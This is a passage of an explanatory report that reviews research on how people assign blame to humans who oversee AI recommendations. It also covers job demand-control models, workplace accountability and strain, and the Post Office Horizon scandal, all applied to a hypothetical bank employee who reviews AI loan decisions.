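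A doctor can choose whether to follow the AI but not what it recommends. When it recommended the standard dose, following it was rated much more reasonable than overriding it, at 5.77 against 3.87. When it recommended the unusual dose, neither choice was rated as highly. Following the advice scored 5.09, and giving the standard dose instead scored 4.55. A doctor who did what most doctors would do was still judged slightly less reasonable for overruling the AI.

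The later study found the same pattern among Americans, but the AI's support raised ratings by only 0.42 points. Ratings for accepting and rejecting the unusual recommendation were now statistically equivalent. Tacconelli and colleagues worded the question differently and told participants to imagine that they were jurors in a lawsuit, so the smaller effect may not reflect a change in attitudes to AI. When the AI recommended the unusual dose, the German physicians rated it as highly as the standard one, which suggests that medical experts may be no more sceptical of such advice than jurors.

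Fifteen of the 16 averages are above 4, the midpoint of the scale. Participants tended to think the doctor's decision was reasonable even though the patient had come to harm.

People seem to judge radiologists more harshly for missing something that AI software has found. Brown University's *Use of AI complicates legal liabilities for radiologists, study finds* (2025) describes an experiment by Michael Bernstein and colleagues in which more than 1,300 people acted as jurors. In one of the two cases, a radiologist failed to see bleeding in a patient's brain. When the story did not mention AI, just over 56% of participants sided with the patient. That figure fell only to 50% when an AI system had also missed the bleeding, but rose to nearly 75% when the AI had found it.

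Some participants learned the AI's false omission rate, the share of scans it clears that actually contain an abnormality. When the AI and the radiologist had both missed the bleeding, this information reduced the proportion siding with the patient from a half to a third. Bernstein suggests that without this information, people tend to assume that AI gets everything right.

The radiologist's workflow also affects blame. In a follow-up experiment, *Radiologist-AI workflow can be modified to reduce the risk of medical malpractice claims*, 282 participants read about a radiologist who overlooked a brain bleed that the AI had correctly flagged. When the radiologist had read the scan only once, after seeing the AI's result, 74.7% of participants sided with the patient. This fell to 52.9% when the radiologist had read it first without the AI and then again with it. The radiologist missed the bleed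 both times but received less blame, presumably because the extra reading seemed careful. AJMC (2026), an American medical news outlet, noted that a second reading might not help when the AI also misses the abnormality.

In all these radiology stories, the radiologist missed something real. The participants knew that when they gave their verdict, but a radiologist who disagrees with the software does not yet know which is right. The stories also leave out false alarms. A radiologist who always deferred to the AI might avoid the penalty for disagreeing but still send many healthy patients for unnecessary tests.

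### When the AI takes the blame

Blame can also shift from a person to software. In *AI as a moral crumple zone*, Hohenstein and Jung (2020) applied Elish's term to the AI instead of the human, in a study of messaging with "smart replies", which are short responses suggested by an app. The participants were 113 students, according to Inverse's *A.I. is about to put a whole new spin on virtual communication*. When a conversation went badly, they assigned the AI some of the responsibility they would otherwise have assigned to the other person. A summary by the US National Science Foundation, which funded the work, says that people in difficult conversations also reported more trust in the AI than in their human partner.

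The result doesn't contradict the driving studies as directly as the title suggests. Participants assigned some of the responsibility to the AI, but the person may still have kept most of it. They were also judging someone they were talking to, not a stranger whose job was to supervise a machine. The result does show that people who have a choice don't always get the full blame, since a person who uses a suggested reply could have written a different one.

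Blame may spread out when there are more candidates for it, which could explain both results. Adding a human monitor reduced the blame on the car, and adding an AI reduced the blame on the conversation partner. But in Awad and Levine's first study, a machine driver received 68 points when another machine monitored it and 57 when a human did. Both cars had two drivers, so the number of candidates can't explain the difference unless participants thought of the two machines as one. Awad and Levine suggest that people may find a voluntary human act a better explanation of an accident than a mechanical one, though they did not test this.

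### Judges, regulators and employers

People therefore blame the human overseer most when she has a visible means of intervening and either misses what the machine missed or overrules it when it is right. They blame her much less when the machine overrides her correct decision or when she has no controls. But these are strangers' responses to a short story, and what happens to a reviewer usually depends on other people.

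Actual jurors hear experts for both sides and deliberate, and many malpractice claims settle before reaching a jury. Tobia and colleagues point out that lawyers negotiating a settlement still consider what a jury would do, so the ratings may matter indirectly. They also stress that participants in their experiment judged cases in which the harm had already occurred. A doctor who is confident that the AI is wrong may reduce the overall risk of a lawsuit by overruling it, because a patient who is not harmed has little reason to sue.

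A court can't hold the car itself liable because, as Porter and colleagues explain, no legal system treats AI systems as legal persons. In court, the blame that participants assigned to the car would have to fall on the manufacturer, the operator or nobody. In Awad and Levine's studies, the car and the company received similar ratings, which may mean that people treat one as standing for the other.

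Legislators can also change who pays, whatever the public thinks. Awad and Levine note that American car manufacturers largely escaped liability for injuries to a car's occupants until the 1960s, because courts attributed crashes to bad driving. New laws then required manufacturers to design cars that limit injuries in a crash. *Unsafe at any AUC* credits the campaigner Ralph Nader with challenging the industry's view that reckless drivers were the problem. Legislators could do the same for automated systems, though Awad and Levine worry that a public inclined to blame the driver will put too little pressure on regulators.

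Real disputes over clinical AI are only beginning to appear. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI in clinical reasoning, cites a September 2026 opinion article reporting that the body that handles negligence claims for England's National Health Service had received its first claims naming AI as a possible factor. The receipt of a claim does not indicate who will be found liable.

Regulators and accident investigators have access to records that participants in vignette studies don't see. The NTSB could examine Uber's software and its supervision of drivers, and it divided the fault more widely than the criminal cases did. Telling participants more about an organisation's choices might bring their judgments closer to an investigator's, but these experiments did not test that.

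For reviewers, the most important gap in the research is how employers assign blame. At the cheese factory, managers held an operator fully responsible for obeying a false alert, but that study questioned only five people. The larger experiments asked the public, or physicians acting as experts, and none asked managers to judge their own staff. If the bank employee confirms a wrongful refusal, the public will probably never hear of it, but her manager will decide whether to reprimand her. That manager may also have chosen the software or set the number of applications she must review in an hour.

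## What does the job demand-control model predict, and how well has it held up?

A manager who raises the number of applications the bank employee must review in an hour, and marks her down for overturning the software, increases the pressure on her and reduces her freedom to decide. Psychologists have long linked both changes to exhaustion. Karasek (1979), in *Job Demands, Job Decision Latitude, and Mental Strain*, argued that researchers had gone wrong by studying pressure and freedom separately. Their results seemed to conflict. Executives and assembly-line workers could both have stressful jobs, for example, but people in higher-status jobs were more satisfied and mentally healthier. Karasek's job demand-control model combines pressure and freedom, and it is the obvious starting point for the third step of the argument about reviewers, that lack of control leads to strain.

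### Four kinds of job

Job demands are the workload, time pressure and conflicting requirements of a job. Karasek measured decision latitude, or control over the job, by combining decision authority (such as having a say in how to do the job) with the use of skills (such as learning new things). In his account, demands energise a worker, who can turn that energy into action if they have enough latitude, perhaps by reordering tasks. Without latitude, the worker can't act on the energy, and it may turn into mental strain.

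High and low levels of demands and control combine to give four kinds of job. The examples in the table come from the ILO Encyclopaedia's *Demand/Control Model* (2011), which sorts American occupations by their average characteristics.

| | Low demands | High demands |
|---|---|---|
| Low decision latitude | Passive: billing clerks, janitors | High strain: assemblers, inspectors, waiters |
| High decision latitude | Low strain: repairmen, natural scientists | Active: physicians, judges, engineers |

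The model predicts the most exhaustion and depression in high-strain jobs. People in active jobs work just as hard but should develop new skills and suffer less. Karasek expected people in passive jobs to become less active and do less problem-solving.

He tested the model on national surveys of working men in the United States and Sweden. He estimated that 34% of the Americans in the tenth of jobs with the most strain had symptoms of exhaustion, compared with 11% in the tenth with the least. The Swedish figures were 49% and 20%. He left women out because housework complicated the relationship between their jobs and their mental health. This was a serious omission because women are several times as likely as men to hold high-strain jobs, according to the ILO Encyclopaedia.

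In the 1980s, Johnson added social support from colleagues and supervisors to the model as a third dimension. In this extended model, the worst job has high demands, low control and low support, which researchers call "iso-strain" because the worker is also isolated. The bank employee would be in that position if she had nobody to ask about a doubtful application.

### Does control offset a heavy caseload?

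Researchers have drawn two hypotheses from the model. The strain hypothesis is that high demands and low control each do harm, and the harms add up. The buffer hypothesis is that control also reduces the harm that demands do. The invented exhaustion scores below, from 0 to 100, illustrate the difference for four reviewers.

| Pattern | Reviewer's authority | Light caseload | Heavy caseload | Added by the heavy caseload |
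|---|---|---|---|---|
| Additive | Low | 40 | 60 | 20 |
| Additive | High | 30 | 50 | 20 |
| Buffering | Low | 40 | 60 | 20 |
| Buffering | High | 30 | 35 | 5 |

A single equation produces both patterns:

Exhaustion = 40 + 20D − 10A − kDA

D is 1 for a heavy caseload and 0 for a light one, and A is 1 for high authority and 0 for low. The last term is the interaction, where k is 0 in the additive pattern and 15 in the buffering pattern. To test the buffer hypothesis, researchers usually fit an equation like this to survey answers and check whether k differs from zero.

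Suppose the bank gives a reviewer real authority but moves her from a light caseload to a heavy one. In the additive pattern, her score rises from 40 to 50, because the authority helps her but the heavier caseload harms her as much as it would have without it. In the buffering pattern, her score falls from 40 to 35. A bank that wants to offset heavier caseloads by giving reviewers more say therefore needs the buffer hypothesis to be true. In *How Changes in Psychosocial Job Characteristics Impact Burnout in Nurses*, Pisanti, van der Doef and colleagues (2016) similarly conclude that if the effects are only additive, more control and support will not be enough in hospitals while demands stay high.

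Karasek was less definite than later accounts of the model suggest. In its simplest form, his theory treated strain as demands minus latitude, which is an additive pattern. He acknowledged that the additive and buffering patterns were often indistinguishable in the data, and he found "only moderate evidence" of an interaction beyond addition. Yet he concluded that employers could reduce strain by increasing latitude without reducing the workload. More latitude would reduce strain under either pattern, but it would make a heavy workload much less harmful only under the buffering pattern.

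### Evidence from surveys

The link between low control and burnout is fairly well established, though its size is uncertain. Amiri, Mahmood and colleagues (2024), in *Occupational Risk Factors for Burnout Syndrome Among Healthcare Professionals*, combined 13 studies of job control and found an odds ratio of 2.39, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.62 to 3.53. If 20 in every 100 health workers with good control were burned out, that ratio would imply about 37 in every 100 among those with poor control (odds of 0.25 rising to about 0.6).

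The studies' results varied widely, however. About 93% of this variation reflected real differences between the studies rather than chance, so the average may be a poor guide to any particular workplace. Each study also defined job control in its own way. A test for publication bias, the tendency of journals to favour striking results, was borderline.

High demands had an odds ratio of 3.14 across 22 studies, and high demands combined with low control had one of 3.03. If low control made demands much more harmful, the combination should have a clearly higher odds ratio than high demands alone. But only three studies measured the combination, and its confidence interval ran from 1.45 to 6.33, so the comparison provides little evidence either way.

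Reviews comparing the additive (strain) and buffering hypotheses have favoured the additive one. Van Der Doef and Maes (1999), in *The Job Demand-Control(-Support) model and psychological well-being*, reviewed two decades of research and found considerable support for the strain hypothesis but less consistent support for buffering. Häusser, Mojzisch and colleagues (2010), in *Ten years on*, continued the review with 83 studies published between 1998 and 2007. Studies with large enough samples almost always found additive effects on general well-being, but the evidence for buffering was very weak overall.

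Counting studies in this way can mislead, because a small study can easily miss a real interaction. *A Meta-analytic Test of Multiplicative and Additive Models of Job Demands, Resources* (Gonzalez-Mulé, Kim and Ryu, 2021) avoided much of this problem by combining 77 samples with more than 141,000 participants. It used raw data or correlations obtained from the original researchers, so the results depended less on which interactions those researchers had chosen to publish. Demands, control and support each had a weak to moderate relationship with strain. In almost all cases, the interaction between demands and control made no meaningful difference.

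One defence of the model, given in the ILO Encyclopaedia, is that a multiplicative interaction, like the one in the equation above, is too restrictive a test for most sample sizes. But in *Occupational stress in interaction*, a study of two groups of nursing-home employees, it was the only kind of interaction that gave consistent results. The 2021 meta-analysis also had a large enough sample to detect an average buffering effect of any practical size.

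Buffering could still occur in particular jobs even if it does not show up on average. *The Demand-Control Model*, a survey of 2,485 workers in health care, transport, banking and insurance, retail and warehousing, found several interactions between demands and control, but only in specific occupational groups. A general finding therefore cannot rule out buffering among reviewers, but an employer that relies on buffering should have evidence from its own reviewers.

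Even the harm from high demands does not appear in every study. *Does Job Support Make Workers Happy?* (Böckerman, Bryson and colleagues, 2017) used Finnish data that linked workers to their employers. Workers with more control reported greater well-being on many measures, as the model predicts, but high demands had no adverse effect.

### Which comes first, the job or the burnout?

*Is Job Control a Double-Edged Sword?* (Konze, Rivkin and Schmidt, 2017) reports that about 80% of studies of the model measured jobs and well-being only once. Studies like these can't show whether a heavy caseload exhausted a reviewer or exhaustion made an ordinary caseload feel heavy. Burnout might also change the job itself, for example if a manager stops trusting a tired employee with difficult decisions.

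Studies usually rely on workers' own answers, which makes this harder to sort out, since the same low mood can affect what people write about their jobs and about their health. Karasek could partly check the answers on decision latitude, because Swedish experts had rated the education each occupation required. Their ratings agreed fairly well with what workers said about their own jobs, and using them gave much the same results. He had no comparable check on demands, and he admitted that someone who describes a job as "demanding" is probably also expressing stress.

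Studies that follow people over time are more informative, and Karasek's was one of the earliest. Between 1968 and 1974, exhaustion and depression became more common among the Swedish men as they aged, but less common among those whose job strain had fallen. *The very best of the millennium* later assessed 45 longitudinal studies and judged 19 of them acceptable in quality. The 19 gave good evidence that working conditions affect later health and well-being, especially when workers reported on their own health, but only modest support for the idea that combining high demands with low control is especially harmful.

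Fagerlind Ståhl, Ståhl and Smith (2018), in *Longitudinal association between psychological demands and burnout*, tested buffering among 1,615 employees of seven Swedish organisations who completed questionnaires two years apart. On scales from 2 to 10, each additional point of demands at the start predicted 0.11 points more burnout two years later, after adjustment for initial burnout. The figure was 0.10 among people with high decision latitude on both occasions and 0.11 among those with low latitude on both. This is almost exactly what the additive pattern would produce, and the interaction was not statistically significant (p = 0.94).

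The effect of 0.11 may understate the job's harm, because adjusting for earlier burnout removes any harm done before the study began. The researchers also sent the second questionnaire only to people still employed by the same organisation, so they would have missed the most exhausted workers if those workers had left.

Pisanti and colleagues found less support for the model when they surveyed 217 nurses at an Italian hospital twice, 14 months apart. Demands, control and support at the start explained only 2% to 8% of the differences in later burnout, and the pattern fitted neither hypothesis. Changes in the job between the two surveys mattered more. Nurses reported more emotional exhaustion, the central part of burnout, if their demands had risen or their control or support had fallen. This suggests that losing authority could be worse for the bank employee than never having had it. However,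 the second questionnaire measured both the changed conditions and the exhaustion, so it can't show which came first.

Pisanti and colleagues tested for the reverse effect and found that burnout at the start did not predict worse conditions later. But Guthier, Dormann and Voelkle's *Reciprocal Effects between Job Stressors and Burnout* drew on much more evidence, combining 48 longitudinal studies with 26,319 participants. Johannes Gutenberg University Mainz's *Award for meta-analysis on the relationship between job stressors and burnout* (2022) reports that stressors and burnout affected each other. Part of the association in the snapshot surveys therefore probably comes from burnout making jobs worse, or making them seem worse. If so, a reviewer who is already exhausted may not recover simply because the bank changes her job.

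### When control doesn't help

Van der Doef and Maes concluded in their review that control softens the effect of a demand only if it is control over that particular demand, as it tended to be in the studies that found buffering. Researchers call this the matching principle, and Häusser and colleagues also thought it explained the pattern in the later studies.

Konze and colleagues tested the idea by surveying 139 employees of an energy company twice over six months. Control over when and how people did their work reduced the effect of a heavy workload on later emotional exhaustion, presumably because people could reschedule tasks. But employees who often had to hide their real feelings, a demand psychologists call emotional dissonance, became more exhausted if they had a lot of control. Konze and colleagues suggest that making decisions and suppressing feelings both require self-control,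 so having to do both wears people out. The study was small and their explanation goes beyond what they measured, but the result shows how control might become a burden.

Karasek had already seen something similar among workers with a great deal of latitude, where symptoms stopped falling as latitude increased and in places began to rise. He warned that giving managers more decisions might increase their strain, although he thought workers in the lowest-status jobs would benefit substantially.

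The matching principle casts doubt on protecting reviewers by letting them overrule the software. The bank employee's caseload is a demand on her time, so the matching form of control would be control over her pace, such as permission to spend 20 minutes on a difficult application or to send some cases to a colleague. The power to overturn refusals does not reduce her caseload, and using it makes her day longer if each override requires a written explanation. That power may relieve a different pressure, the discomfort of confirming refusals she thinks are wrong, but tests of the model that measure demand only as workload would not detect this.

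### Demands and resources

The job demands-resources model includes a wider range of job characteristics. *The Job Demands-Resources model* introduced it as a more flexible alternative to earlier models, including Karasek's. As Fagerlind Ståhl and colleagues explain, a demand is any aspect of a job that requires sustained effort and therefore takes a physical or psychological toll. A resource is any aspect that reduces that toll, helps people achieve their goals or helps them develop. Decision latitude is one of many resources, along with feedback, support from colleagues and opportunities to learn. A researcher studying reviewers could count fear of blame as a demand, and a clear explanation of the software's recommendation as a resource.

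Supporters of this model also expect resources to buffer the effects of demands. *Beyond the Demand-Control Model* (2010) tested 16 pairs of a demand and a resource, and in 15 of them the two interacted to predict how much people enjoyed their tasks. Resources mattered most when demands were high. But people can enjoy a task that exhausts them, so this is not evidence that resources prevent burnout. *Job demands-resources theory* does cite evidence that resources buffer the effect of demands on burnout. The Swedish study found no such effect for decision latitude or for trust and cooperation among colleagues.

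*A meta-analytic examination of the correlates of the three dimensions* found that emotional exhaustion was more strongly related to demands than to resources. This fits the additive pattern and suggests that a bank with exhausted reviewers should look at the caseload first.

The new model's flexibility also makes it harder to refute. If any harmful feature can count as a demand and any helpful one as a resource, a failed test may mean only that the researcher chose the wrong pair. The ILO Encyclopaedia also objects to treating demands only as costs from which resources are subtracted, because this leaves out a prediction of Karasek's model, that high demands promote learning when the worker has enough control.

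### Where does a reviewer's job belong?

The bank employee could be in any of the four kinds of job. If she has a heavy caseload and the bank penalises her for overriding the software, her job is high strain, like that of the inspectors in the ILO Encyclopaedia's list. If she has the same caseload but can set her own pace, investigate cases and overturn decisions freely, her job is closer to active. If she has few applications and no real power, it is passive, and the model would predict a loss of initiative but not severe exhaustion. A reviewer in a passive job might therefore start rubber-stamping without being burned out, a case the argument does not cover because it attributes rubber-stamping to strain.

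Weak override power is only one part of low decision latitude. One employee may be free to arrange her day but unable to change any decision, while another may have the final say on every application but work at a pace set by the software. Both could get the same score on a questionnaire that asks about freedom at work in general terms. Epistemic access is even harder to place in the model, which covers whether workers can use their skills but not whether the screen shows them enough information to judge a case.

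The model also has no separate variable for blame for outcomes. Karasek noted that ordinary measures of "responsibility" mix demands with latitude, and the ILO Encyclopaedia treats responsibility as a combination of high demands and high latitude. That may fit a surgeon or an executive, but a reviewer in a moral crumple zone is answerable without having that latitude. If a researcher counted the reviewer's responsibility as a sign of control, the job would look better than it is.

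Karasek's American questionnaire covered speed, effort, the amount of work, shortage of time and conflicting demands, but not what happened to workers when something went wrong. Two bank employees with the same caseload and latitude would get the same job strain score, even if one could lose her job over a single bad loan and nobody ever questioned the other about hers. One could treat fear of blame as an extra demand, and studies of accountability at work do examine it as a possible source of stress.

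## Is being held accountable a source of strain, and does authority relieve it?

Workers who answer for expensive mistakes can suffer more strain, but apparently not from the responsibility alone. The closest industrial precedent for reviewers is factory workers who watched over computer-controlled machines. *Attentional demand and cost responsibility as stressors* (1989) reports a field experiment with such workers and a survey of employees in a wide range of jobs. Strain was higher only in jobs where workers had to watch closely what was happening (high attentional demand) and their errors could be very expensive (high cost responsibility).

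A second paper from the same year, *Double machine operation and psychological strain* (1989), followed operators of computer-controlled drilling machines as they rotated through three conditions: running one machine, running two, and running two with high responsibility for the products. Running a second machine increased strain only when responsibility was high. Because the same operators worked under different conditions, differences in personality can't easily explain the result.

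The drilling study had no condition in which operators ran a single machine with high responsibility, so it can't show whether responsibility would have been stressful without the extra machine. The other 1989 paper suggests that it would not have been. If reviewers react the same way, the bank employee who checks loan decisions would feel little extra strain from answering for a few easy applications, even for large loans. Her strain would rise if she also had to concentrate on file after file. The bank could then help her by reducing either the concentration the job requires or the consequences she faces for a mistake.

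Both papers varied or compared attention and responsibility, but not the operators' authority. They show that accountability can make a demanding job more stressful, but they do not show that a lack of control causes the stress.

Researchers in the same field did develop a way to measure these features separately. In *Advanced manufacturing technology and work design*, Wall, Corbett and colleagues listed control, cognitive demand, production responsibility and social interaction as the features of automated factory work most likely to affect operators. In *New measures of job control, cognitive demand and production responsibility*, Jackson, Wall and colleagues then developed five questionnaire scales to measure the first three. The table applies each scale to the bank employee.

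| Scale | What it would mean for the bank employee |
|---|---|
| Timing control | Whether she decides when to take each application and how long to spend on it |
| Method control | Whether she decides how to check it |
| Monitoring demand | How constantly she has to watch for errors |
| Problem-solving demand | How often she meets a case with no obvious answer |
| Production responsibility | How much her mistakes could cost the bank |

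Answers from two samples of shop-floor employees fitted a model in which the five scales measured different things. Separate scales avoid the problem Karasek saw in ordinary measures of "responsibility", and researchers can use them to find jobs high in responsibility and low in control, as in a moral crumple zone. But the scales, like Karasek's model, leave out epistemic access.

### Expecting to be judged

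Most later research deals with felt accountability, a worker's own expectation of having to justify decisions to someone who can reward or punish. Hall, Frink and Buckley (2015) treat it as a state of mind in their review, *An accountability account*. Two bank employees with identical contracts can differ in how accountable they feel, perhaps because one has seen a colleague reprimanded. A worker can feel accountable without being evaluated, as long as they think an evaluation could happen.

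The review covers 57 workplace studies published since 1998. They generally found that people who felt more accountable also reported more job tension, but some linked accountability to higher job satisfaction and others to lower. Some found a U-shaped relationship, in which low and high accountability had the same effect and moderate accountability had the opposite one. Hall and colleagues suggest that people need some accountability to motivate them but that too much causes strain.

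The association between accountability and strain can be weak and mixed, as Laird, Perryman and colleagues found in *The Moderating Effects of Personal Reputation on Accountability–Strain Relationships*. They surveyed 470 employees in many occupations, asking about accountability first and about tension and mood about six weeks later. Felt accountability had a correlation of 0.20 with job tension, so it accounted for about 4% of the differences in tension between people. But employees who felt more accountable also tended to be more satisfied (0.25) and less depressed at work (−0.28). After the researchers adjusted for age, sex, position, length of service and general temperament, accountability had almost no relationship with tension on average.

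People who described themselves as generally enthusiastic and determined also tended to feel more accountable. Similarly, when Baur, Frink and colleagues tested a new accountability scale in *Individual Accountability in Organizations* (2018), high scorers were less anxious and more likely to believe that their own actions determine what happens to them. If accountability were simply a stressor, one would expect the opposite.

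One reason may be that the questionnaires measure how important someone's job is as well as how exposed they are to blame. The scale that Laird and colleagues used includes the statement "I often have to explain why I do certain things at work". A surgeon with a devoted team could agree with that as readily as a clerk whose manager questions every decision. People who answer for a lot at work often have good jobs and considerable control over them. Employees who answer for decisions they can't control may be a small part of such a sample, so an average could easily hide any strain they feel.

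### Does autonomy remove the strain?

If the argument about reviewers is right, accountability should mainly harm people with little control. Hall and others tested a version of this in two studies published in 2006, which Hall and colleagues summarise in their review. The first study measured job tension and job satisfaction, and the second measured satisfaction and emotional exhaustion. More accountable people were more tense, more exhausted and less satisfied, but accountability did not appear to harm people who had enough autonomy in their jobs.

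Researchers have mostly failed to find this buffering for job demands in general. Two studies of accountability can't outweigh the meta-analysis by Gonzalez-Mulé and colleagues, but the findings may not conflict, because the two studies concern a different kind of pressure. If the bank employee can overturn a refusal, she can act on her doubts about a decision she will have to answer for. By the matching principle, authority should therefore relieve fear of blame more than the strain of a heavy workload, and it might buffer only the first.

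The 2006 studies have weaknesses as a test of accountability without control. They measured how accountable and autonomous people felt but did not change anyone's job, so they can't rule out that calm, capable employees were given more freedom. Autonomy is also broader than authority, and a reviewer can have a lot of autonomy but no power to change a decision. The studies also did not test epistemic access. A reviewer who gains the power to overturn any decision but can't tell which ones are wrong has more to answer for and is no better able to avoid mistakes.

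More autonomy does not always help. *Relationship Between Ethical Climate and Burnout*, a study of Colombia's electricity industry, found that more autonomy was associated with more stress. It suggests that highly trained staff with flexible work put in longer hours, a pattern it calls the autonomy paradox. The industry also had to justify all its processes, which created a lot of paperwork. A bank employee would be in a similar position if she were free to override the software but had to explain each override in writing, which would also leave a record for someone to criticise.

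### A good reputation as a source of authority

Laird and colleagues mainly studied reputation, but their results may be more relevant to authority than the results on autonomy are. They argue that people with a good reputation at work are monitored less, have more freedom to decide, get the benefit of the doubt when someone questions a decision, and can depart from what others expect without being penalised. The kind of authority that matters for reviewers includes this protection from being penalised for using a power.

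Employees who felt more accountable had more job tension if they thought their reputation was weak, and less if they thought it was strong. The study's coefficients imply that a one-standard-deviation increase in felt accountability went with about 0.14 standard deviations more tension for employees whose perceived reputation was one standard deviation below average, and about 0.08 less for those one standard deviation above. Depressed mood followed the same pattern.

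These effects are small. Reputation's interaction with accountability explained about 2% of the differences in tension. Employees also rated their own reputations, although Laird and colleagues cite earlier work in which such ratings largely agreed with those of coworkers. They also caution that strain might make people feel more accountable. An exhausted employee could easily come to think that her manager is watching her and that nobody respects her.

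Still, the result suggests that a rule giving every reviewer the same power to override may not give them the same authority. A new employee who overturns ten refusals in a morning knows she may look careless, while a respected underwriter who does so looks experienced. The bank would have to protect the new employee from that suspicion before the rule could relieve her strain.

### When accountability helps and when it harms

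Other studies have looked for conditions that make accountability neutral or even welcome rather than threatening. Wikhamn and Hall (2014), in *Accountability and satisfaction*, found in one North American and one European organisation that the relationship between accountability and job satisfaction depended on how much support employees thought the organisation gave them. The person's fit with the job also matters. In two samples, Lanivich, Brees and colleagues (2010), in *P-E Fit as moderator of the accountability*, found that people who felt highly accountable in a job that suited them were more satisfied and less depressed.

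Resources such as time, equipment and help from colleagues seem to matter most for people who answer for someone else's actions. In *Accountability for others, perceived resources, and well being* (2011), Zellars, Hochwarter and colleagues studied this in samples of 201 and 182 people. According to the review by Hall and colleagues, people with few resources became more tense and less satisfied the more they had to answer for others, while those with plenty of resources showed a U-shaped pattern.

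Of the situations this research covers, answering for others is perhaps the closest to reviewing. The bank employee may have to defend a recommendation that the software produced. A supervisor who answers for a junior colleague can at least ask what the colleague was thinking and explain how to do better next time. The employee usually can't do either with the software, so her position may be worse than that of the people Zellars and colleagues studied.

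The strain also depends on what a person must answer for. Under outcome accountability, an employer judges people by their results, and under process accountability, by how they reached a decision. Hall and colleagues cite an experiment by Siegel-Jacobs and Yates in which outcome accountability increased the stress of deciding. A bank that judges its employee by whether borrowers repay holds her accountable partly for luck, since some carefully approved loans will default. If it judges her by whether she read the file and followed up obvious inconsistencies, she can meet the standard on every application. Process accountability would therefore bring what she is blamed for closer to what she controls without giving her new powers, but only if she has time to follow the process.

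### Conflicting and unclear expectations

Many employees answer to several people at once, which researchers call a web of accountabilities. Role conflict arises when those people want incompatible things and the employee has to decide whom to disappoint. In role ambiguity, she doesn't know what others expect or how they will judge her, so she can't tell whether a decision is safe. Laird and colleagues argue that both can make accountability more stressful.

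The bank employee could easily face both. The sales department wants quick approvals, the risk department wants few bad loans, and the compliance department wants a reason for every override. If she approves a doubtful application, she may please sales and alarm risk. She may also not know whether her next appraisal will count the errors she catches, the files she closes or how often she agrees with the software.

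Giving her the final say would not settle this conflict and might make it worse, because each department could then treat the result as her choice. A manager relieves some of the conflict for her by stating which aim comes first and accepting the consequences for the others. Laird and colleagues likewise recommend that organisations reduce ambiguity through better communication, since many employees are unsure what their task is, how to do it and how the result will be judged.

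Role conflict and ambiguity may also help explain why researchers disagree about accountability. Two reviewers may both strongly expect to have to justify their decisions. One knows her manager will ask whether she followed a reasonable procedure, and the other expects an argument among three departments after something has gone wrong. They could give the same answers on an accountability questionnaire, but the second has much more to worry about. Anaesthetists, who also spend much of their time watching equipment, may know both situations. Laird and colleagues cite a study in which accountability was one of four themes that contributed to anaesthetists' stress.

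### A test since 2020

Li, Liu and Yu (2022) asked in *Dancing in Shackles* whether accountability could both improve people's work and exhaust them. They surveyed 294 office workers in China three times, two weeks apart. The workers rated their accountability in the first survey, their workload in the second, and their exhaustion and performance in the third.

Felt accountability predicted both better performance and more emotional exhaustion, with standardised coefficients of 0.262 and 0.217. A coefficient of 0.217 means that workers who were one standard deviation higher in felt accountability were about a fifth of a standard deviation higher in exhaustion. Much of the link with exhaustion ran through overload. People who felt more accountable were more likely to feel that they had too much to do (0.547), and people who felt overloaded were more exhausted (0.363). Multiplying the two gives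 an indirect effect of 0.199. (The article's text gives −0.220, but its table agrees with the multiplication, and a negative figure would contradict its own conclusion.)

This suggests how fear of blame might wear reviewers out even if nobody gives them more cases. An employee who expects to defend every decision may check each file twice, write longer notes and take work home, all of which add to her workload. If her bank cut her caseload, that would probably help, but it would not remove the fear that created the extra work.

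The surveys were close together, and Li and colleagues did not measure exhaustion at the start, so workers who were already exhausted may have felt both more accountable and more overloaded. The workers also rated their own performance. Those who felt an uncontrollable drive to work were unexpectedly less exhausted, which Li and colleagues tentatively attribute to conditions in China. Li and colleagues did not test whether autonomy protected workers. They assumed that accountability harms people partly by reducing their sense of autonomy. If true, this would complicate the 2006 result, because accountability and autonomy could not vary independently. For example, a bank that watches its reviewers more closely would also make them feel less free.

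### When the blame arrives

All of these studies concern people who expect someone may judge them. Being blamed is a different experience, and it can do harm that no questionnaire about ordinary working life would detect. An employee might work in a review role for years without much anxiety and then suffer badly when blamed for one decision.

Psychologists use the term moral injury for lasting distress after a person does, fails to prevent or witnesses something that violates their moral beliefs. Many also apply it to betrayal by a trusted authority. Moral injury differs from burnout, which builds up through ordinary work and need not involve any sense of wrongdoing. The bank employee could suffer moral injury if she confirmed a refusal against her judgment and later learned that the applicant had lost a home. She could also suffer it through betrayal, if the bank had assured her that the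 software was sound and then blamed her for trusting it.

Britain's Post Office scandal shows how severe the second kind can be. Subpostmasters ran many local branches under contract to the Post Office, a state-owned company. They had to use its Horizon accounting software, which sometimes showed shortfalls that did not exist. The Post Office demanded that they make up the shortfalls and prosecuted many of them for theft, fraud or false accounting. They were held accountable for Horizon's figures without the epistemic access they needed to challenge them. They could count the cash and look at their branch's own transactions, but they could not examine the underlying system to find out whether it had caused the discrepancy.

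Courts later overturned convictions, and a public inquiry heard evidence of depression, bankruptcy, broken families and suicide. Some managers began to doubt their own honesty or competence because the Post Office told them that nobody else was having such problems. The case leaves little doubt that being blamed for a computer's errors can devastate people. It shows less clearly how much of the damage came from lacking control, because the managers also lost their savings, their livelihoods and their standing in places where everyone knew them.

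Authority to stop a decision can reassure a reviewer before anything goes wrong, because it gives her some way to protect herself, but it may make her feel guiltier afterwards, because she could have used it. Better information would be more likely to help at both stages. It gives her a chance to catch the error beforehand, and a record of what was on her screen could later show that she had no reason to suspect one.

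### From machine operators to AI reviewers

The factory studies apply best to reviewers who must concentrate for long periods and whose errors are expensive. But a machine operator who damages a batch of parts usually finds out quickly, while the bank employee may wait years to learn that a loan has gone bad and may never learn that an applicant she rejected would have repaid. The delay could make the expectation of blame less vivid, or it could leave her with a growing number of decisions for which she might still be blamed. The 1989 results don't indicate which is more likely.

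The office surveys cover many more occupations, but they measure accountability for a person's work as a whole. A reviewer is accountable for particular decisions that someone else's system proposed, so the surveys probably understate the strain in the worst review jobs and overstate it in those where a second opinion is welcome and nobody tracks the reviewer's performance.

Horizon differs most from ordinary review. The subpostmasters ran businesses and handled cash, and their contracts and the criminal law exposed them to losses that few salaried reviewers face. An employee who wrongly confirms a loan refusal is much more likely to be reprimanded than imprisoned. But like the subpostmasters, she will find it hard to show that an error was not hers if the bank trusts its software more than its staff and only the bank can examine the software.

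## What is known about the working lives of people who review AI output?

People who review AI output often describe the work as repetitive or rushed, but researchers have seldom asked whether they fear blame for it. The research is recent and consists mainly of interviews, small field studies and records of what reviewers approved, along with a few surveys of exhaustion.

### Tutors who checked a learning assistant

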